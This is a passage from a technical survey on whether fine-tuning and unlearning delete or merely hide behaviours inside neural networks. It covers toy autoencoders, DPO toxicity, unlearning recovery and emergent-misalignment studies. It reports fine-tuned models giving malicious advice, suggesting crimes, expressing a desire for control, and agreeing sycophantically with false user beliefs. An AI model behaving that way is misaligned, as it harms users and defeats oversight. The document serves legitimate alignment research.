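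In an exploratory, unreviewed blog post, *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Arshavir Blackwell suggests that internal and external change can run in opposite directions. Blackwell fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four kinds of text, then used a crosscoder to compute an index of internal change. Blackwell also used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, with 0 meaning no change. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

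| Fine-tuning text | Index of internal change | Change in output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Instructions and answers (Alpaca) | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The text with the most internal change had the least effect on the output, and the text with the least internal change had the most. Blackwell reports a rank correlation of −0.80 and describes it as a "qualitative phase transition" in large models. Four points are too few to support that claim, since a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur one time in six if the rankings were unrelated. Across all twelve runs the correlation was +0.71, which Blackwell attributes to larger models scoring higher on both measures.

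The ranking also depends on how one measures internal change. Training on Alpaca produced the lowest crosscoder index, but when Blackwell compared the activations directly, it had changed those in the late layers more than training on any of the other texts. Blackwell's explanation is that the instruction data put existing features to new uses, while the other texts required new features. That would fit the results on refusal, and it would mean that a crosscoder index built to detect new features tends to miss the kind of change Galichin and colleagues describe.

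## Telling hidden activity from deleted activity

When B appears inactive and a probe can no longer detect it, training may have deleted the information or left it in a form that this probe cannot detect. An experimenter can test this by trying to restore B, but the attempt can fail because the repair was the wrong one, or appear to succeed when it has only made an output larger. The small network of Samanta and colleagues illustrates both mistakes, because the contribution of every attribute in it is known.

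### The cost of removing a shared direction

Suppose A and B each have a direction of length 1 in the activations, and let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between the two. Subtracting everything that lies along B's direction also removes part of A. The squared length of what remains of A is

$$1-\rho^2$$

which is 0.64 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 0.19 at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = -1$, where the two directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains.

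A different linear edit can spare A if the directions differ, but it has to amplify something else. Put B's direction at (1, 0) and A's at (0.6, 0.8). The edit must send (1, 0) to zero, which leaves only the second coordinate, 0.8, from which to rebuild A. It therefore has to send (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. Anything else that the network stores along the second axis is stretched by the same factor. In general, an edit that removes B and leaves A exactly as it was must stretch some activations by at least

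$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The required amplification is 1.25 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 2.29 at $\rho = 0.9$. No edit can remove B and preserve A when their directions are the same or opposite. At $\rho = 0.9$, an edit that removes B completely without amplifying anything leaves A with at most 44% of its length.

Samanta and colleagues imposed exactly opposite directions on some of their networks, but training can also produce nearly opposite ones. With a trainable encoder, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. When the researchers arranged the data so that A and B never occurred together, this rose to 116 of 240.

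Hiding B can increase the error on A much less than removing B does. B's output has its own row of weights in the decoder and its own bias, so with the encoder frozen, a penalty on that output does not affect A's output. The error on A stayed at 0.0203 in 30 networks trained this way. Removing B's direction raised it to 0.0457, and LEACE, a standard erasure method, raised it to 0.0440. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe can't read the erased property, but it guarantees nothing about A. Training that penalises errors on A could therefore favour hiding B over removing its direction, although hiding was the only option in these networks because the encoder was frozen.

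### Recovering the right feature

A silent output has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, because it gives every input the same score. An output that ranks every input with B below every input without B has an AUROC of 0.

Restoring B's old bias with the encoder frozen brought the average back up to 0.815. To see why, take an input that contains only B, at strength $m$. The number that reaches B's ReLU is

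$$z_B = q_B\,m + b_B$$

where $b_B$ is the bias and $q_B$ measures how strongly B raises its own score. $q_B$ was still positive in all 100 networks. Training had silenced the output by making the score negative, mostly through the bias.

Suppose $q_B$ is 0.5 and the suppressed bias is −0.6. B at full strength then gives −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the experimenter raises the bias to −0.1, the output for B becomes 0.4. A has the opposite direction, so A alone gives −0.6 with the raised bias and the output stays at 0.

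Samanta and colleagues compared this with a repair that sounds just as reasonable. They left the suppressed bias in place and replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, so that a negative score would show up in the output. In the example, this raises the output for B alone to 0.1, but A alone gives 1.1. The table shows the averages for the 100 networks on ordinary mixed inputs.

| | AUROC for B | Squared error, B present | Squared error, B absent |
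|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.0000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.0014 |

The two repairs look almost equally good when tested only on inputs containing B. Inputs without B show that one recovery is false, since the absolute-value output for B averaged 0.766 even when the input was entirely empty. A claim to have recovered hidden activity is therefore weak without tests on inputs where that activity should be absent.

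An output with an AUROC of 0.159 still carries a good deal of information about B, because reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.841.

Restoring the bias moves the threshold but cannot change the order of the scores, so other attributes that interfere with B's score still cause errors. The AUROC was 0.946 when each input contained either A or B alone, and 0.840 when the researchers added other attributes in the background. Restoring the bias is a useful test of what suppression did, but it requires a copy of the old bias from an earlier version of the network.

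The shared axis did not matter for this kind of hiding. The researchers repeated the experiment at 15 angles between A and B, from opposite to perpendicular, and the recovered AUROC was always between 0.810 and 0.817. Overlap therefore explains why removing B damages A, but not why B could disappear and return.

The type of network matters more. With a GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, suppression shrank the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC stayed at 0.851, almost as high as before. In networks with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias brought the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. The first encoder was frozen in these networks too, but the layer after it had changed.

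### When the encoder can change

Samanta and colleagues point out that a frozen encoder preserves the information about B by construction, so they also let the encoder learn at different speeds. When its learning rate was 1% of the decoder's, the length of B's column $e_B$ fell from 0.2000 to 0.1623, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.806. At 10%, the length was 0.0126 and the probe's AUROC was 0.528. When the rates were equal, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the same 30 networks with frozen encoders.

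Some of this would have happened without the penalty on B. In a control that unfroze the encoder and trained only for reconstruction, the linear probe scored 0.784. $e_B$ can also shrink without the penalty. The table compares the two runs that trained only the other 15 outputs, one with B present and one with B always zero, to another run that trained only B's output. All three started from the same 30 silent networks. The table also includes results from a more flexible probe that combines many small decision trees.

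| Further training | Length of $e_B$ | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

B's own loss, including the penalty, damaged B's encoding comparatively little. The other outputs caused nearly all the damage, and only when B was present in their inputs.

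Samanta and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Write $v$ for B's column in the encoder and $\xi$ for the amount by which B differs from its average on a given input. The error on the other outputs is then some vector $a$, which does not depend on B, plus a disturbance $Cv\xi$, where $C$ describes how a shift in the activations appears in those outputs. Squaring the sum gives a term for each part and a cross term. If B is independent of the other attributes, the cross term averages to zero, and the loss on the other outputs is

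$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}[C^{\top}C]$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B and $n$ is 16. The added term is the average squared disturbance. It can never be negative, so the best value of $v$ for the other outputs is zero. If gradient descent changes only $v$, in very small steps, every part of $v$ that disturbs the other outputs decays exponentially. A part that disturbs none of them stays as it was.

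The theorem holds only if B is independent of the other attributes, the rest of the network stays fixed, and B does not affect which ReLUs are active. The experiment broke the second condition because all the weights outside B's own output were learning at once. The theorem therefore offers a reason for the shrinkage, but the comparison between the second and third rows of the table establishes that it happened in these networks.

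Independence is the condition that matters most outside toy networks. If B is correlated with something the network must still output, the cross term might not vanish, and keeping B may improve the other outputs. Facts in a language model are seldom independent of everything else the model has to predict, so the pressure that erased most of B's encoding here could be much weaker there, or reversed.

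### A probe that still finds B

After the other outputs had shrunk B's encoding to about an eightieth of its original length, the linear probe did no better than chance at detecting B, but the tree probe still scored 0.718. Information is deleted only if no method can recover it, so B was still only suppressed.

Much of this remaining signal probably comes from the roughly 21% of inputs in which no other attribute is present. On these inputs, the activations are exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a tree can separate the two however small the difference. Perfect separation on these inputs and guessing on the rest would give an AUROC of about 0.69.

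Noise easily hides such a signal. When the researchers added random noise a tenth the typical size of the original activations, the tree probe's score fell to 0.506. Before the encoding shrank, the same noise had hardly affected the score (0.915 with noise, 0.931 without). Whether B still exists therefore depends partly on how precisely one can read the activations, and a later layer that works with noisy inputs might not be able to use what is left.

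In the run in which B was always zero, the linear probe's score dropped but the tree probe's barely changed. Most of the information about B was therefore still present, but it had become harder for a linear probe to read.

### Preference training and toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early example of hidden activity in a language model. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model even then, and its tendency to produce abusive text. Between its attention layers the model has layers of 4,096 units each. A unit compares the activations $x$ with its key vector $k_i$, and adds its value vector $v_i$ in proportion to the match:

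$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the GELU. Some of the value vectors make abusive words more likely. The researchers found them by training a probe to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy, and looking for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Subtracting one of these from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction does affect what the model writes.

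They then trained the model on pairs of continuations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Each set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The activations reaching the toxic units had shifted, so they matched the keys less well and triggered the units less strongly.

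The shift came from tiny changes in many earlier units. Most of those units' value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the shift, but they could still contribute to it because of the GELU, which gives a unit that is inactive on a given input a slightly negative strength. The unit therefore adds its value vector with the sign reversed.

When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic units easier to trigger, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This is less complete evidence of recovery than the absolute-value repair would require, because making toxic units easier to trigger might raise toxicity in any model, including the original GPT-2, and all the prompts were chosen to provoke it. The model predicted ordinary text no worse than before, which makes general damage less likely but doesn't rule out a new source of toxicity. The comparison of the weights is stronger evidence that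 the toxic vectors survived.

Their account of how DPO works has held up less well. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) changed only the toxic units in several original models, setting them to their activation levels after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. So the toxic units can remain while most of the change in behaviour comes from elsewhere in the network.

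### Wrappers and gentle fine-tuning

The wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small synthetic models is a more local form of hiding. They could often find it in particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network, and removing a few weights restored the old capability. Lee and colleagues suggest that their own result was more spread out because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, discourages departures from the original model, but they did not test this.

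The finding that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities also depends on how "capability" is defined. Jain and colleagues say that a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer on every input in the relevant domain. This lets them study capabilities that don't affect the output. But B would count as lost under this definition once its linear probe fell to chance, even though the tree probe could still detect it.

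They also studied gentle fine-tuning, often with learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below those of pretraining. In the small autoencoder, B's encoding mostly survived when the encoder's learning rate was 1% of the decoder's, and almost vanished at 10%. The two settings are too different for these percentages to carry over, but the comparison is a reason to expect wrappers when training changes the earlier layers very little, and to be less confident of finding them when it changes those layers a lot.

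### Unlearning in language models

Developers sometimes want a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private information about a person. Machine unlearning tries to remove it without training a new model from scratch. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues in general terms that the absence of the knowledge from the output is poor evidence that it has been removed. Its analysis sets an upper limit on how much of the knowledge shows in the output and a lower limit on how much remains in the internal state. The final readout can make the upper limit very small, but the lower limit depends only on the earlier layers, as with the frozen encoder. Unlearning methods that also train the earlier layers could reduce the lower limit, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

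Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined individual neurons to tell whether unlearning deletes a fact or hides it. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers that probability. Deleting a fact should weaken the positive contributions, whereas hiding it should leave them in place and strengthen the negative ones. They used several standard unlearning methods to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about celebrities. In most cases, the negative contributions strengthened more than the positive ones weakened. They call the neurons responsible for the stronger negative contributions "spurious unlearning neurons".

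Yang and colleagues then retrained the models briefly on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. The starting score was guaranteed to be 0% because the researchers had kept only the questions that the model got wrong after unlearning. Each question had three possible answers, so a model that began guessing at random would rise to 33% without remembering anything. Accuracy rose clearly above 33% for four of the six existing methods. After retraining on unrelated instructions, it did so for none of them, although Yang and colleagues describe most of the models as having recovered knowledge in this case too.

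The same problem affects the evidence for their own method, which penalises growth in the opposition. After retraining, the model's accuracy was only about 15%, and they conclude that the method removes the knowledge. But a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers would also score low, whether or not it still has the facts. Their readings of the intermediate layers are more informative. They checked whether each layer favoured the correct answer over a wrong one, so chance was 50%. The layers scored about 50% after their method, but after one of the older methods, several late layers favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time. As with the absolute value, a score that far below chance requires information about the correct answer.

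Such tests can also bring back something other than the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) separated the standard wording of an answer from the name it contained. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording and left the name largely intact.

### Reversible forgetting and relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sorted the results of unlearning by whether brief retraining restores the lost performance, and whether the model also gets worse on material it was supposed to keep. They gave Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, 100 unlearning requests in a row, using a method that directly raises the loss on the unwanted text. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on that text and 65.5% on the text it was supposed to keep. The table shows both accuracies for three learning rates, and the average distance the activations had moved before any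 retraining.

| Learning rate for unlearning | After unlearning (unwanted, kept) | After retraining (unwanted, kept) | Internal distance before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8, 14.4 | 80.8, 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1, 6.2 | 80.0, 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0, 0.0 | 2.1, 1.8 | 133.2 |

The outputs had collapsed in all three cases, and only the internal distance showed in advance which model would recover. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, particularly when one is ten times as aggressive as another, but the difference in distance is very large.

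Retraining used the unwanted text itself, so the models may have learned it again. They probably did to some extent, because several ended up better on that text than the original model, by as much as 4.9 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had sharpened the relevant features, but a simpler explanation is that the models had just been trained on the text used to test them. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the text would show how much of the recovery is new learning.

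The accuracy on the kept text, which rose from 6.2% to 65.0% after retraining on other text, is better evidence. A short run could hardly have taught the model that much about language from scratch, so the general ability must have survived the collapse. This doesn't show that the specific unwanted knowledge also survived.

The model in the last row did not recover, but it had lost everything else as well, so it suffered general damage rather than selective deletion. The researchers came closest to selective deletion with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the unwanted text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. They describe this as "seemingly irreversible" and free of catastrophic side effects, but accuracy on the kept text also fell by 14.1 points. The retraining was also milder than in their main experiments,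 where retraining on a tenth of the unwanted text was enough to restore performance.

Other recent work measures the internal change directly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimated the average shift that unlearning causes in a model's activations and found that counteracting it recovered much of the lost knowledge. Recovery was much weaker in a control, which suggests that an arbitrary disturbance would not have the same effect. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports an unlearning method that moved the activations 5.9 times as far on prompts about the forgotten subjects as on harmless ones. The method therefore changed more than the output, but activations can move a long way and still carry the same information. One of the study's measures of how much could still be extracted fell by only 30.8%.

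### What a network that never learned the class would do

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran a recovery test on image classifiers and included the missing comparison. They took a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, fine-tuned it on ten classes of images, and used 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features specific to the forgotten class. Removing these features from the original network lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

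For each picture of the forgotten class, the researchers then pushed these features in the unlearned network towards their values in the original one. On both datasets, doing this in at least one of the three layers they tested raised accuracy on the class above 80% for 8 of the 12 methods. They conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

One of those eight methods, retraining, fine-tuned the pretrained network on only the other nine classes. The network's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 99.6% when the researchers edited the ninth layer. They plausibly take this to mean that bird features from pretraining were still there. But fine-tuning had never taught this network to answer "bird", so that answer cannot have been hidden in it.

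The edit itself may have produced the "bird" label. It brings in information about the picture from the original network and amplifies the difference between the two networks tenfold. An edit that strong could move the activations so far from the nine familiar classes that "bird" is the only label left. The reported accuracies all come from pictures of birds, the forgotten class. Making the same edit on pictures of trucks would show whether the network calls those birds too.

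A network trained without the class can also serve as the matched control. A forgetting method that trains the network on random labels reached 100% on birds in the ninth layer, 0.4 points more than the network that had never learned the class. This test therefore barely distinguishes a network that learned the class and was made to forget it from one that never learned it. A method that resets some of the layers, by contrast, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but it could also mean that the later layers had lost the ability to turn bird features into a label, while the features remained.

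*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses the same kind of reference for language models, comparing the next-token probabilities of unlearned models with those of a model retrained without the unwanted text. Methods that only make that text less likely ended at a KL divergence of about 5 to 7 from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the earlier probabilities ended at about 2 to 4. The first group of methods made the unwanted text far less likely than it was for the retrained model, and also distorted predictions on the text the model was supposed to keep.

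## Training one behaviour and measuring the others

Unlearning tries to remove a known behaviour, B. In the forward test, an experimenter instead trains a network on another behaviour, A, using examples that never mention B, and then checks whether B has changed. B could be a language model's accuracy on medical questions or its tendency to suggest a crime.

Many studies of this kind measure only what the model writes. This is enough to show that training one behaviour changed another, but finding out whether the two share a computation requires intervening on the model's internal activity.

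### Warmer answers, more errors

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether training a model to be warmer, which looks harmless, changes its other behaviour. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

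The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe the worst individual conditions.

Some questions included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on the same questions without the belief. Only about four points of the gap are therefore specific to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The gap also widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad.

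The study has unusually good controls. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, and errors changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. Fine-tuning on rewritten conversations alone therefore did not cause the effect. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one benchmark. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm replies were shorter, but correcting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

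A system prompt asking for warmth also raised errors in the two models tested, though less consistently. That suggests the link between warmth and error already existed in these models and that fine-tuning made use of it. But Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the training data and the prompts, so two explanations remain open. The features that produce warm writing may also make agreement more likely. Or the warmer training replies may have been slightly more agreeable despite the instruction to preserve their content, in which case training rewarded agreement directly and agreement was not a side effect.

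### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and researchers have also studied the internal activity that accompanies it. When Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the effect on unrelated questions disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two sets of training text are nearly identical apart from the intent they imply, so the code itself cannot explain the malicious answers to unrelated questions.

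Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with a different control in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated new secure and insecure answers to the coding requests. They also generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

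Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained matched controls on good answers from the same field. Each model then answered eight unrelated questions 30 times each. The models trained on harmful answers gave harmful but coherent answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, while the controls did so at most 0.42% of the time, or once in 240 answers.

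Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. Vetter and colleagues used only one seed, so their results don't show how much the rates vary from run to run. The choice of training data may also matter, since Wang and colleagues got less misalignment from insecure code than from bad advice, a difference they attribute to how they generated the data.

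A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in what models do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles. Wang and colleagues also found that their code models were more likely to express a desire for control, while their advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in both behaviour and mechanism.

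### Features that produce the broad effect

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism by model diffing. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They compared each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had strengthened most and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

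The strongest of these, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Their explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. Wrong advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so strengthening the features for such characters lowers the loss. The same features also make other bad behaviour more likely, even kinds that never appear in the fine-tuning examples, so on this account the behaviours are entangled through a shared feature.

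OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features that had weakened the most. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no incoherent answers. But steering the original model away from such protective features often did little to make it misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen features that drive misalignment and weaken others that hold it back.

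Steering can disturb a model in many ways, so these results need to be compared with the effects of steering with random features. Vetter and colleagues made this comparison in three of their models. They steered with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that had shifted most, and with others chosen because their descriptions suggested misalignment. They scored each feature at the most effective strength that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, and the chosen ones 2.22% to 4.63%. The descriptions therefore helped identify features that cause misalignment, though only one chosen feature in five had a clear effect. The strongest, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning did in any model.

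However, the size of a feature's change did not predict how well the feature worked for steering, and most of the features that changed the most had no obvious connection to alignment. Features that differ between two models are therefore only candidates for a causal role.

Adding a feature to an untouched model shows that the feature can produce misalignment. An experimenter can test whether fine-tuning worked through that feature by subtracting it from the fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues found that the two tests can give different results. Subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across all three subjects.

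Internal measurements can also reveal a change that the output doesn't show. Wang and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect answers mixed in different proportions. Clear misalignment required 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably stronger at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

### Why the lesson spreads

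A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change in no other way. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why this doesn't happen. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to push training towards other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well while staying better aligned in general. This suggests that ordinary training seldom finds a narrow solution, though one may still exist.

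A short calculation shows how gradient descent could favour the broad solution. Suppose that the score $y$ of a wrong answer depends on a general feature of strength $p$ and a narrow one of strength $n$:

$$y = u_p\,p + u_n\,n$$

Here $u_p$ and $u_n$ are the sensitivities of the answer to each feature. A gradient step that raises $y$ increases $p$ by $\eta u_p$ and $n$ by $\eta u_n$, so the two features contribute $\eta u_p^2$ and $\eta u_n^2$ to the rise in $y$. If pretraining gave the general feature a sensitivity of 1 and the narrow one 0.1, the general feature contributes a hundred times as much. Training would strengthen it first simply because the answer was already more sensitive to it.

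Two results are consistent with this view. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, which is higher for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the first gradient step of fine-tuning is already coupled to broad misalignment, and that the strength of this coupling depends on the intent behind the data.

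Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with the idea that the broad solution is easier, because broad misalignment appeared in their runs only after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The internal change may begin early but become visible only when it is large enough to push whole answers over the judge's threshold, as happened with the toxic persona feature at 5% incorrect data. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. But if the internal change does begin early, a model whose training stopped sooner could still have some of it, so its output alone would not show that the problem had been avoided.

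The geometry of features offers an alternative to the persona account. Vetter and colleagues describe work by Gouki Minegishi and colleagues in which fine-tuning data were more likely to cause emergent misalignment when the data's features lay close to toxic features. Interference between overlapping directions would produce this result whether or not the features are related in meaning.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because models may well place related meanings close together. Their predictions differ for features that overlap by accident. If a harmless feature happened to lie near a toxic one, the geometric account predicts that training on the harmless feature would cause some misalignment, while the persona account predicts none unless some character in the pretraining text links the two.

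The assistant feature suggests another route. Every answer begins after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a change in the model's processing at that point could affect answers on every subject, even if the model had learned nothing about villains. Answers are sensitive to the end of the prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, appended random tokens to eight test questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. Depending on the model, the average spread in harmfulness scores was between 51.5 and 74.1 points on a 100-point scale. But this test does not show that fine-tuning has its effect at the marker. Showing that would require restoring the original model's activations at the marker alone and checking whether the answers became harmless.

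### Do different misaligned models work the same way?

If training on medical advice and training on insecure code both strengthened one general feature, the resulting models should change along similar directions. Soligo and colleagues reported that they did, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the form of the training data. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as computer code gave a rather different direction, with a similarity of 0.46 to the original.

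They also edited the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. This is good evidence that misaligned models do not all share one misalignment direction. But it is odd that removing an almost perpendicular direction had such a large effect. Without the result for a random direction, it is unclear whether the insecure-code direction was suppressing misalignment or this model is easy to disturb.

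Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a single feature in GPT-4o that worked for both code and advice. They used a different model and a different way of finding directions, and their code models had the most distinctive pattern of active features. The findings may therefore differ only in degree.

Li and colleagues propose that distance from the training data explains the spread better than any general direction or persona. For each of 822 test questions, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from those of the average training prompt. Questions closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, which fits the entanglement view. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 in the models without the harmful fine-tuning.

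The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between individual questions, and it comes from the layer that gave the best result. In the three advice datasets, open-ended questions were also closer to the training data and left more room for a harmful answer, which could explain some of the correlation. The insecure code dataset did not have this confound, and the correlation appeared there too.

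The evidence against the persona explanation is weaker. When Li and colleagues used a system prompt to make the original models act evil, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after training on insecure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a persona. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 after training, while in Gemma it produced +0.69. Training could also strengthen a persona feature mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same dependence on distance. The results do rule out a change of character that affects every question equally.

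Similar directions would not show that the models share parts, since different parts of a network can write to the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each of the three resulting models, they copied each head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked among the top five of 368 by this measure in all three models.

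The researchers then did the reverse, replacing the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's output. For comparison, they did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Bad advice about | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
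| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. In finance and sports, these few heads accounted for most of the effect. In medicine, more than half of the misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the network must also have contributed.

To test whether the shared heads do the same job, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the output of the three heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the transplant restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. This is the most direct evidence that separately trained models share some computation. However, the transplants changed the scores of prewritten answers, all from the medical model, and Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether the three heads alone change what the models write. They used only nine test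 questions. All three models had learned from bad advice, so the experiment did not compare training on advice with training on code.

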